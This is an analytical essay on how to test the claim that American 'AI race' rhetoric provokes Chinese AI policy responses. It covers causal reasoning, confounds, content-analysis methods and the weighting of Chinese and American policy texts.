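# Measuring whether threat framings cause rival states' AI policy responses

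## What the self-fulfilling claim says and what would prove it

Since about 2017, American officials, company heads and analysts have often described artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest with China that the United States has to win. This is a threat framing, meaning public language that presents AI, or a rival's AI, as a decisive danger or a contest that a country must win. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, quotes the plan's statement that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Vladimir Putin also used a threat framing in 2017, when he said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), opens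 with that line.

Some analysts make the self-fulfilling claim, that talk of an AI race between the United States and China helps to cause one. On this account, China's leaders hear that the United States is racing for a decisive weapon, conclude that they must not lose, and start racing themselves. The claim is about cause and effect between two governments, so evidence can support or weaken it. If it is true, Washington could make a dangerous race less likely with calmer speeches, while giving up almost nothing. But calmer speeches would change nothing if Beijing ignores what Washington says, and they would do harm if the current speeches deter Beijing.

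In its strong form, the framing is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI far beyond them, but writers often blur the two. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, quotes the commission's definition, under which AGI would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Most people would call that superintelligence. Definitions matter for measurement because a government can spend heavily on factory robots and hospital software without pursuing AGI, so whether it is "racing" depends on what the race is for. Critics of the race metaphor at Lawfare, a site on law and national security, also point out that military AI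 development has no fixed endpoint.

### Where the claim comes from

The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from a 1948 essay by the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who defined it as a false account of a situation that prompts people to act in a way that makes the account true. In his main example, a rumour that a solvent bank is failing makes depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. He also mentioned two nations that believe war between them is inevitable and keep arming in response to each other's precautions until war comes.

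Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at the start, but people who borrow the phrase tend to drop this condition. If the bank in his example had been insolvent all along, the rumour would have been correct, and the queue at the door would have been a symptom of the insolvency rather than its cause. Anyone applying the idea to AI therefore has to show both that China was not racing when the framing began and that the framing then made it race.

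*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), an early warning about AI rhetoric, treated the race narrative as already partly true. It assessed the risks of the narrative alongside those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a higher chance of conflict. But it also acknowledged that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy", since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced that it meant to lead the world.

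Grace Werner's essay *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024) gives the fullest statement of the mechanism. Werner argues that American AI companies address their warnings to Washington, but China is listening too. If China's leaders accepted the premise that falling behind means permanent subjugation, they would have reason to catch up or, if they could not, to stop AI development altogether. Chinese acceleration would then justify more American alarm, and the cycle would repeat. The ways of stopping development that Werner has in mind are a disruption of advanced chip production or even a move on Taiwan. Neither would increase China's AI spending, so a study that counted only spending would record no response in the worst case Werner describes.

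Merton's definition also requires that the belief be false at the start. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk and co-author of the 2018 paper, argues this about the US-China race in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a long passage that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he says the story of a race for global dominance was a fiction from the beginning and in important respects still is, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. His co-author on a later study made the causal claim in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, saying that the fiction is dangerous partly because it could fulfil itself.

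*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) repeats the causal half of the claim, that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. The source cited for that sentence is Werner's essay, which reasons plausibly from incentives but does not test anything.

It is also awkward to hold both halves of the claim at once. According to the Transformer account, American race talk goes back to 2017. Yet Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI, and Rendall and his co-authors saw no obvious sign of a race to superintelligence a year later. On its face, most of a decade of framing has passed without the predicted response. Defenders can reply that the AGI version of the framing took hold only after ChatGPT appeared in late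 2022, or that leaders react only once the talk passes some threshold. Both replies are reasonable, but defenders have to name the date or the threshold in advance. Otherwise they could always say the response hasn't come yet, and no observation could count against the claim.

### Rival accounts

One rival account is that the race was already under way and the framing merely describes it. Realist scholars of international relations, who explain rivalry by shifts in power, see US-China competition as the result of a rising state approaching a dominant one. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of 62 academic publications, found a body of work that treats the AI contest as real and points to military investment on both sides. *Nuclear fallacy*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, attributes the race to what the winner would gain. The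 first state to reach AGI would benefit so much that each government fears the other's success more than it fears an unsafe system, and that fear can arise without any threat framing.

Katja Grace pointed out on the AI Impacts blog in April 2026 that people may be building AI very fast even if going fast is not in their own best interest. Realists and the Lowy commentary need speed to actually be in a state's interest, while the self-fulfilling claim needs only that leaders come to believe it is. Rendall and colleagues note, as evidence against a race, that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing and that Washington has allowed Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions.

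On a different account, the framing, or the resolve behind it, deters the rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that once it is clear the United States will decisively win, it can offer China a deal. China's leaders will then know, in a line Amadori and colleagues quote, that "their only option is to come to the table". Strictly, it is the visible lead that deters China in this argument, and the talk matters because it persuades Americans to build the lead and persuades Beijing that they mean to keep it. Rendall and his co-authors object that this assumes China would not launch a preventive war first. Werner similarly objects that a state may become more willing to take risks if it believes others are locking it out of a vital technology. Aschenbrenner himself expected China to be a formidable adversary if it mobilised, so even the deterrence account allows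 for a period in which the rival races.

Another possibility is that Beijing acts for domestic reasons and largely ignores what Americans say. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke put long-term development goals at the centre of Chinese AI policy, above all a move away from low-cost exports. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Party has long asked what the technology can do for its own economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Jinghan Zeng, whom He and Heeks cite in their review, argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise its own local governments, companies and intellectuals. If so, Chinese threat language could increase without an American cause. The review also reports the opposite suspicion, that American securitisation (treating an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures) partly drives Chinese securitisation.

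### The chain from a speech to a budget

After someone in the United States utters the framing, four further things have to happen before there is a response.

1. The framing reaches the people who decide Chinese AI policy, and not only the scholars and diplomats who read American documents for a living.
2. Those people believe it.
3. The belief changes a decision, so that they choose something they would otherwise not have chosen.
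4. The decision changes spending, policy or organisation, which requires ministries, provinces and firms to carry it out.

Belief is the most ambiguous of these, because it can mean two things. In the stronger sense, a Chinese leader might come to think that AGI really is decisive. In the weaker sense, the leader might think it a fantasy but still conclude that the Americans believe in it and will act accordingly. Rendall and his co-authors expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes the stronger belief doubtful. Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper allows for the weaker one, since people who find AGI far-fetched may still want to stay ahead in an important "normal" technology, and that would justify some of the same actions. But a response of this weaker kind would look like ordinary industrial policy, which the domestic account also predicts.

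A chain can be weak even when every link is likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four links has a probability of 0.6, given that the links before it held. The whole chain then holds with probability

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.1296,

or about 0.13. Suppose a researcher now proves one link beyond doubt, say by finding that the Politburo read the speech. That link rises to 1, and the chain rises only to 0.6³, or about 0.22.

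Repetition helps the claim by making at least one response more likely. If each of ten speeches had an independent 0.13 chance of causing a response, the chance of at least one would be about 75%. But the speeches are not independent, because the same few leaders judge all of them. If their belief is a settled attitude that the speeches do not change, and only the other three links vary from speech to speech, the chance drops to about 55% and cannot exceed 60% however many speeches there are.

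The usual evidence is partial, as one remark from Shanghai shows. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference there when Washington released the AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. So the text had reached informed people in China within days, and at least one of them thought it was shifting an internal argument. But the participant named no decision, and this is a single comment made with an American in the room.

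The chain is complete only when the rival changes its AI policy, spending or organisation, so a verbal reply is not enough either. He and Heeks document that Beijing regularly condemns American technology policy as "cold war mentality" and has vowed to counter "containment". Such statements show that Beijing noticed the framing or the policy that came with it. But they are easy to make, and they are aimed at third countries and the Chinese public as well as Washington. A government can denounce a race while taking part in it, or promise retaliation that it never funds. Conciliatory statements should be treated the same way, so a Chinese speech praising cooperation does not prove that China is not racing.

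### The effect is a difference, and half of it is invisible

*Y*₁ is China's response with the framing, and *Y*₀ is what China would have done over the same period without it. The effect of the framing is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀. Researchers can observe only *Y*₁, because there is no second China to compare and no one can rerun the years since 2017 without the framing.

The usual mistake is to compare spending after the framing with spending before it, rather than with what spending would have been without it. Suppose an index of Chinese state spending on AI stood at 100 before the framing and 140 some years after it (these figures are again invented). All four accounts are consistent with that rise of 40, so the rise alone doesn't show how much effect the framing had.

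| Account | With the framing (observed) | Without it (never observed) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling claim | 140 | 105 | +35 |
| Race already under way | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| Domestic reasons | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| Deterrence | 140 | 160 | −20 |

The disagreement is entirely in the column that nobody can fill in from records. Two of the rows are identical, so a well-run study that found no effect would not show whether China was racing anyway or pursuing other goals. Answering that requires looking at what the money bought. A state-led push for AGI would presumably concentrate computing power in a few places, and Transformer's article reports no concerted move by Beijing to do so.

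Every method of testing the claim uses a stand-in for *Y*₀, such as the earlier trend in Chinese spending, a sector or country that the framing did not affect, or survey respondents who read a different text. Each stand-in is useful only to the extent that it resembles a China that never heard the framing.

### What else could have produced the response

A stand-in fails when there is a confound, which is something else that changed along with the framing and could itself have influenced China's AI policy. Three confounds recur in this subject.

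- **Capability shocks** are sudden public demonstrations of what AI can do. ChatGPT set off much of the American talk about AGI, and Chinese officials could see ChatGPT for themselves.
- **Export controls** are US legal limits on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. A Chinese ministry that funds chip factories may be answering the embargo, whatever it thinks of the speeches.
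- **Domestic aims** are goals China would have anyway. An ageing workforce is a reason to automate in any year, including the years of loudest American alarm.

Washington widened its export controls in October 2022, and ChatGPT appeared the following month. Either could have caused a jump in Chinese activity in 2023, as could the rhetoric that grew up around both. In May 2024 China announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry, which Werner lists as one of China's responses to American restrictions. But the fund was also the third round of state investment in chips within a decade, so the speeches, the controls and a long-standing domestic programme explain it about equally well.

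Export controls raise a further difficulty, because the framing may have helped to cause them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the China technology analyst Paul Triolo, traces them partly to the idea that governments can control AI by restricting computing hardware, with China as the main target, at a time when many in Washington saw AGI as winner-take-all. If that is right, the framing contributed to China's response on chips through American law, even if Chinese leaders never heard or believed it. This would still be a real effect of the framing, and a prophecy could fulfil itself that way, but softening the speeches while leaving the controls in place would not remove it. A study therefore has to state whether it measures the total effect of the framing or only the part that depends on Chinese leaders hearing it.

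Finally, Chinese policy may cause American threat rhetoric rather than result from it. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer's history dates American fears of losing an AI race from that document. American rhetoric and Chinese ambition would appear to rise together over those years, so the rhetoric might be mistaken for the cause even though the Chinese plan came first. Werner's feedback loop makes the direction harder to establish, because each side's move is both a response and a provocation, and a correlation over several years cannot separate the two. Precise enough dates can help, because a Chinese decision whose drafting began before an American speech cannot be a response to it.

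## Content analysis of American texts: measuring the threat framing

Before researchers can compare the dates of American speeches with the dates of Chinese decisions, they have to decide which speeches count as threat framings. They do this by content analysis, which means sorting passages of text into defined categories by a written rule, by hand or by machine, and counting them. The resulting series, such as the number of threat framings per month, measures the supposed cause but not what China did.

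### Turning a framing into a number

The choice of texts limits what a measure of threat framing can show. Newspapers show what American readers came across, official websites show what the government said publicly, and lobbying letters show what companies wanted. The researcher then picks a unit (an article, a paragraph, or a single statement) and writes a rule for deciding whether it contains the framing. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) repeats four conditions that Cappella and Jamieson set in 1997 for calling something a frame. A frame must have identifiable ideas and wording, appear commonly in journalism, be easy to tell from other frames, and be recognizable to people other than the researcher.

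To check that last condition, two coders learn the rule, practise on sample texts and then code the same passages without consulting each other. Here is an invented result for 100 passages:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 30 | 10 |
| **Coder A: no** | 10 | 50 |

The coders agree on 80 passages, which sounds good. But each of them said yes to 40, and two people who handed out 40 yeses at random would, on average, both say yes to 16 passages (0.4 × 0.4) and both say no to 36 (0.6 × 0.6). They would agree on 52 by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders filled:

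κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call 0.58 moderate. A careful team would look at the 20 passages the coders disagreed on, rewrite the rule and code again. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement beyond chance, and it works for any number of coders.

Poor agreement between coders matters for the self-fulfilling claim because random coding errors blur the difference between months with a lot of threat framing and months with little. Any real link to Chinese spending then looks weaker than it is, so a study may miss a real link because its coders were sometimes guessing.

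Some researchers use close reading instead of counting. For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a single researcher analyzed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, marking passages of one to six lines and writing memos on the assumptions the witnesses shared. Close reading can detect a race framing that nobody states outright. But with only one coder, there is no kappa to measure agreement between coders, and six hearings are too few for a monthly series.

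### Counts from before ChatGPT

For *Mainframes* (2020), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019 for one frame, "AI competition". The frame covered any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, including companies, so it took in arms races, Sputnik moments, battles for talent and ordinary business rivalry. The researchers also recorded whether each writer used the frame to motivate a change, used it to explain the state of the world, or criticised it.

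The number of articles with the frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most uses were explanatory. In the United States, the people who most often used the frame to motivate came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. Among foreign institutions, the French and Russian governments used it this way most often.

A peak in 2015 fits poorly with histories that date American race talk from 2017, though the peak may not be robust. In *RheFrameDetect*, Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021) counted 293 articles with the frame in the same three outlets over the same years, of which 249 came from Reuters and one from Foreign Affairs. The trend therefore mostly reflects one news agency's coverage, and the figures for the early years are based on very few articles. It is also unclear whether the number or the share of articles with the frame is the better measure.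 The rising number matters more if Chinese officials react to how much race talk reaches them, but the share may matter more if they are trying to judge the American mood.

Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, extended the search to 7.9 million articles from 325 US news sources, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. Their program recorded a competition frame whenever AI appeared within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "strategic advantage". It found 1,702 such frames, and their share again peaked in 2015 before levelling off. The largest source was PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases, with 380. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it supplied about 30% of the total. AI companies made up 36% of the organisations mentioned in these articles, and US government bodies 17%. Many of the competition frames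 presumably came from firms describing their markets.

Ghosh and Loustaunau built a program to find the same frame automatically, and their borderline examples show how broad the rule was. It excludes "trade war" because the phrase is not about AI, and a company "under fire" from Washington because only one side is acting. But it includes a sentence about the Chinese firm iFlyTek beating American companies in speech-processing competitions. The human coders also counted a news story about robots that lost points because they could not get out of a car, although that story is unlikely to make anyone in Beijing feel threatened.

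The human coders agreed on 97% of articles and 87% of paragraphs, but the paper doesn't report kappa. About 7% of articles and 7% of paragraphs contained the frame, and two coders who each said yes at random at that rate would agree about 87% of the time. If chance agreement was 87%, kappa would be a respectable 0.76 or so for articles and roughly zero for paragraphs. The paragraph coding was probably better than that, since a program could hardly learn to reproduce random labels and the frame may have been more common in the sample that two people coded, but the raw percentage isn't enough to confirm it.

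The program first flags articles, then examines paragraphs only in those articles. The best article model found about a quarter of the framed articles. The best paragraph model found 87% of the framed paragraphs (its recall), and 76% of the paragraphs it flagged had the frame (its precision). F1, a kind of average of recall and precision, was 0.33 for the article model and 0.81 for the paragraph model. Together, the two steps would find roughly a fifth of the framed paragraphs (0.25 × 0.87). The miss rate is also unlikely to stay constant, because the program's vocabulary comes from articles published before 2020, when few journalists wrote about a race to AGI. A changing miss rate could distort the measured trend.

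### Language models as coders

Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MDAF*, used a large language model to code the texts. They collected China-related pages from the official websites of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence) from January 2009 to February 2025. After cleaning, they had 11,142 pages, which they split into 24,848 passages. Their unit of analysis is one statement or action by one actor towards another. The model labels each unit's issue area, attitude and stated motive, how far the policy has advanced, and who is speaking.

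The attitude label separates "verbal conflict", such as warnings and condemnations, from "material conflict", such as sanctions and restrictions. Researchers need this split to distinguish the effects of the words from those of the export controls. Another label records how far a policy has advanced. Between 2017 and 2024, 46% of the American units stated only an intention, while 49% described something under way or finished. In the other four countries, the share under way or finished was between 58% and 69%, so American texts about China contained more statements of intent and fewer reports of action.

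Three doctoral students coded 356 units by hand, with an average alpha of 0.907. Measured against their labels, the model's F1 was 0.94 for threat motives and 0.95 for economic interest, but only 0.52 for motives concerning international order and 0.32 for those concerning a country's own allies. The weak result on order motives does not show up in plain accuracy, which was 0.868. Only 13.2% of the units had that motive, so a program that always answered no would have scored the same. The model's average F1 on motives also fell from 0.77 to 0.59 when it had to pick a motive directly, without first reasoning in free text. Two teams using the same model and categories could therefore find different trends if their instructions differed.

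In the American economic texts, cooperative signals dropped sharply after 2017, and officials increasingly described trade, technology transfer and supply chains as threats. This timing fits the histories that date the start of AI race talk to 2017. It also points to another confound. American hostility to China was rising in all areas in those years, so a Chinese reaction to tariffs or to the general hostility could be mistaken for a reaction to talk about AI. The texts cover all of China policy and exclude everything companies and lobbyists said on their own websites.

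### Three races under one word

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) identifies economic, geopolitical and ethical frames as the most prominent in American AI policy debate. Testing the self-fulfilling claim requires finer categories, because "race" can refer to market share, weapons or AGI. If Beijing believed these framings, each would give it a reason to respond in a different way. Transformer reports that David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined winning as a world that runs on "the American technology stack". Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying of military AI that "speed wins". Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a belief in Washington that whoever reaches AGI first gains a permanent strategic advantage.

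| Framing | What the winner gets | Response to look for in China |
|---|---|---|
| Economic race | Markets and technical standards | Subsidies, exports, wider use in industry |
| Military race | Better or faster weapons | Defence budgets, quicker deployment |
| AGI as a decisive weapon | Lasting dominance | Concentrated computing power, secrecy, sabotage of the leader |

Speakers often combine economic and military framings, so a coder should be able to give one passage several labels. The AI Action Plan, for example, promises "broad economic and military benefits" in a single sentence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks combining the two helps American AI firms win government patronage.

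A count that merges different threat framings could easily miss the change that matters most. According to The Cairo Review, American concern about the misuse of advanced AI in general turned into concern that China might reach AGI first around 2021 and 2022. Under Trump the race talk continued, but officials disagreed about AGI, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction". A count of the word "race" could stay level while the AGI framing rose and then fell. A researcher who compared that count with Chinese policy would find no relation, even if Beijing had followed the AGI talk closely.

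### Who promoted the race story

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, is a documentary history of how the technology industry used the race narrative from 2017 to 2025. Liu covered much of this history in the Transformer article, in which those promoting the narrative nearly always want something from it. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and both won large defence contracts in the same period. Opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and invoke it in every proposal, including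 one for looser copyright rules on training data.

People have also used the race story to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, invoked China in favour of tighter chip controls, while the chipmaker Nvidia said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A simple count would score both as race talk, though Chinese officials would surely care which side won. Recording what each speaker was asking for would help. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, does this for one demand, that a country must give up safety oversight to win. AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* gathers similar cases up to 2023. In one, twelve former security officials warned in September 2021 that antitrust action would help China, and within a week their ties to large technology companies became public.

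This kind of history is good evidence about motives. Rendall and colleagues note that the lobbying resembles earlier cases in which groups with privileged information, and a stake in competitive policies, exaggerated foreign threats. But self-interest doesn't make a statement false, since Palantir would profit from belief in a Chinese threat whether or not the threat was real. The history is weaker evidence of how common race talk was, because a collection of examples does not show what share of American talk about AI they made up or whether that share grew. It offers very little evidence of effects abroad, because lobbying records in Washington cannot show that a Chinese official decided anything differently.

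Some of the institutions that study the framing are also involved in the policy debate around it. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded CSET, which Liu's article lists among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China. Anyone who publishes a count therefore has good reason to publish the coding rule and the texts with it.

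### Which texts Beijing is likely to read

Much of the most prominent material is aimed at Americans. The campaign against SB 1047 urged Californians to contact their state legislators. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, mentions a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos casting China as a technological threat. If every text is weighted equally, a few hundred press releases will outweigh one presidential order. Chinese officials presumably give more attention to documents that carry government authority, but that remains a guess until someone checks which American texts they cite.

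A researcher could weight each text by its issuer's rank, which the MDAF labels would allow, or count only the American texts that Chinese officials and state media quote. But Chinese outlets may pick the harshest lines to suit a purpose at home, and then the second method's measure of the cause would already include part of the response.

Public texts can also misrepresent what officials think. Amadori and colleagues quote Axios reporters who said that, whatever was said publicly, every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to keeping China from winning in AI. If so, a count of public texts would understate the threat framing in the Biden years. If Chinese diplomats or spies learned of these private views, Beijing was reacting to framing that the count missed. The stronger public framing under Trump might partly reflect officials saying openly what their predecessors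 had said in private.

### The reverse test: Washington reads China's 2017 plan

The self-fulfilling claim can also be studied in reverse, by asking how Chinese texts affected American policy. This is easier because so much of the American record is open. The United States changed its AI policy within a few years of China's July 2017 plan, and the question is how much the plan's wording contributed to that change and how much China's actual capabilities did.

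The order of events is consistent with the wording. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told a security summit that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. China's AI plan sets milestones for the same three years. In August 2018 the United States established the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired. The commission recommended in its 2021 report a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. WIRED traced the export controls of October 2022 to officials including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission. These events connect a rival's text to actual policy, with named people involved at several of the steps.

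Washington may have reacted to rhetoric about China's AI plans, but what it heard was often an American retelling. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2019 the head of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote that Western executives had heard of Xi Jinping declaring something like a space race or a Manhattan Project around AI. Beijing's own targets for 2030 are more prosaic. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) gives them as a $100 billion AI industry and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries.

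The evidence also suggests that Washington responded to rivals' resources as well as their words. Putin's 2017 remark about ruling the world was far more menacing than anything about industrial output, but the commission's alarm and the later chip controls centred on China, which had the money, the engineers and the companies. This comparison is weak because the two countries differ in so many ways. The commission itself cited both plans and capabilities when it wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, explains the rivalry without relying on rhetoric. A state that cannot easily tell a rival's civilian technology from its military technology has reason to worry whatever the rival announces.

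Schmidt's forecast for 2025 was wrong for the most advanced models. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones by a matter of months in evaluations over the past year. The alarm therefore overstated Chinese capabilities, though extrapolating from real growth can also produce a wrong forecast.

In a content analysis, coders could classify every passage about China in the commission's report, and in the hearings and speeches before it, by whether it rests on a Chinese aim, a resource such as money or data, or something a Chinese system had actually done. If the wording drove Washington, passages that rest on aims should have jumped after July 2017 without a matching jump in performance. Qian sorts today's claims that China is catching up in a similar way, and argues that many of them rest on mistaking ambitions for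 achievements and resources for useful capabilities. Even a clear result would apply only partly to Beijing, because American companies could lobby Congress with their own version of the Chinese plan, and nobody has shown that anyone in China promotes American speeches in a comparable way.

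## Content analysis of Chinese texts: measuring the response

A Chinese document can itself be a response, if it orders ministries to spend money or reorganise laboratories. It can also record why people responded, if the writer gives reasons. Few documents do both. Government plans set targets without explaining in any detail whose speech or technology prompted them, while scholars explain their worries at length but have no power to give orders.

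### Which texts carry weight

A text is authoritative if it counts as the view of the Party or state because of who issued it. Researchers need to know a text's intended audience as well as its issuer's rank, because high-ranking people also write for foreigners.

| Text | Standing | What it can reveal | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council plans, Central Committee recommendations | Highest; ministries and provinces must act on them | Targets, deadlines, priorities | Officials |
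| Leaders' speeches to Party meetings | Very high | What leaders want officials to do | Officials, later the public |
| Leaders' speeches at international events | Very high, but diplomatic | Positions towards other countries | Foreign governments |
| Ministry rules and frameworks | High within the ministry's field | Which risks and industries it manages | Companies, officials |
| Party journals and newspapers | Depends on who signed the article | Arguments the Party is willing to circulate | Party members |
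| English-language state media | Low as a guide to policy | How Beijing wants to look | Foreigners |
| Think-tank and academic articles | None, though some writers advise officials | Fears and reasoning | Specialists |

Nobody in China outranks Xi Jinping, but staff of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, agreed in *Kimi and Xi* that his July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai felt like a speech for the world. Irene Zhang read its opening, about the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where American scientists launched the field of AI, as an olive branch to Washington. She thought the middle, on inclusiveness and the world's cultures, was meant for developing countries. Xi also set out some policy, calling for laws, monitoring and emergency response to keep AI under human control, in a passage translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. But a coder who scored the whole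 speech as an instruction to ministries would mostly be counting diplomacy as domestic policy.

Speeches to Party meetings are better evidence, but they can be published long after they are given. *Qiushi*, the journal of the Party's Central Committee, scheduled a Xi speech on internet governance for its issue of 1 December 2026, according to the Hong Kong news report *習近平《求是》刊文：過不了互聯網這關，就無法過長期執政這一關* (HK01). Xi had given the speech to the Politburo on 28 November 2025. A researcher who dated it by publication would be off by about a year, and might attribute it to American speeches made after Xi gave it.

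State media sometimes publish the same material for domestic and foreign readers. In 2026 a *People's Daily* commentator interviewed Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, about superintelligence. In the Chinese text (People's Daily, 2026), the commentator remarks that some developed countries have the accelerator "floored", and Zeng warns against letting AI turn into an arms race. China Daily published excerpts in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), with a disclaimer that the views were not necessarily the paper's and a note about a foreign open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. The interview shows that talk of an AI race had reached a Party newspaper, where both men treated the race as something to avoid, but it doesn't show what any ministry thinks.

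English-language state media react to American statements faster than anyone, but their reactions are the least useful evidence. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* rebuts a *New York Times* opinion piece published a few days earlier. Chinese-language outlets can be nearly as quick. A *Global Times* report on three Anthropic researchers' fears, translated by David Cowhig (2026) in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, was online in China two days after the American outlet Axios ran the story. That is good evidence that American warnings reach Chinese readers, which is only the first step by which a speech could affect a budget.

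### What Chinese military writers worry about

The most direct study of how Chinese specialists react to the United States is *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, from Lancaster University's repository. It covers every article in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in the title, a set of 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 with more than 800,000 characters. Most of the writers were military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. The study combined a reading of every article with software that counted words and listed those that appeared next to "USA".

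Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and they mention it more often than all other countries combined. The writers treat American success as the standard China has to meet, a main source of anxiety and a model to copy. Wang Li of China Electronics Technology Group wrote in 2017 that the Americans were trying to widen the gap and that China "urgently needs to catch up". The study found that the writers greatly admired American AI and were more interested in catching up than in overtaking. It also found a few sceptics, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague idea of AI could do the armed forces more harm than good.

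The sample exaggerates the enthusiasm, a limitation acknowledged in the study, because people who write about military AI mostly believe in it. The title rule also misses articles that use a different word, such as "combat", instead of "military". No second coder checked the reading. All the articles are public, so they give some insight into the Chinese military's views but are not its official position.

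The self-fulfilling claim depends on which American developments the writers reacted to. The study names three triggers for the surge of interest in 2015 and 2016.

- In late 2014 the Pentagon announced the "Third Offset", a strategy of using new technology to keep its military advantage. Chinese writers took AI to be at the centre of it.
- In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go.
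- Later that year the White House published two papers on AI policy and research, which many Chinese strategists took as a sign that AI was becoming a national strategy.

AlphaGo was a capability shock. The White House papers were research plans, and China's plan of July 2017 resembled them closely enough for two American analysts to accuse Beijing of using "America's own plan". Copying a policy because it looks sensible is different from arming because a speech was frightening. The Third Offset comes closest to a threat framing, since it was openly about staying ahead of rivals, but it came with weapons programmes that gave Chinese officers reason to worry whatever the Pentagon called them.

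Two of the articles suggest that Chinese writers did not need American race talk to worry about falling behind. The oldest, from 1988, describes American software for military decisions and says China should have "some sense of urgency", so the habit of comparing China with the United States and feeling alarmed is about three decades older than the race framing. The other is a 2016 article on how AlphaGo worked and what armies might do with it, by Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University, who also co-wrote the most cited paper in the sample. Hu argued that a military that falls behind in machine intelligence may never catch up, because a war may not leave it enough time. American speeches are supposed to have created almost exactly this belief in China, but Hu drew it from AlphaGo and an American military software project, a year before most histories say the race talk began.

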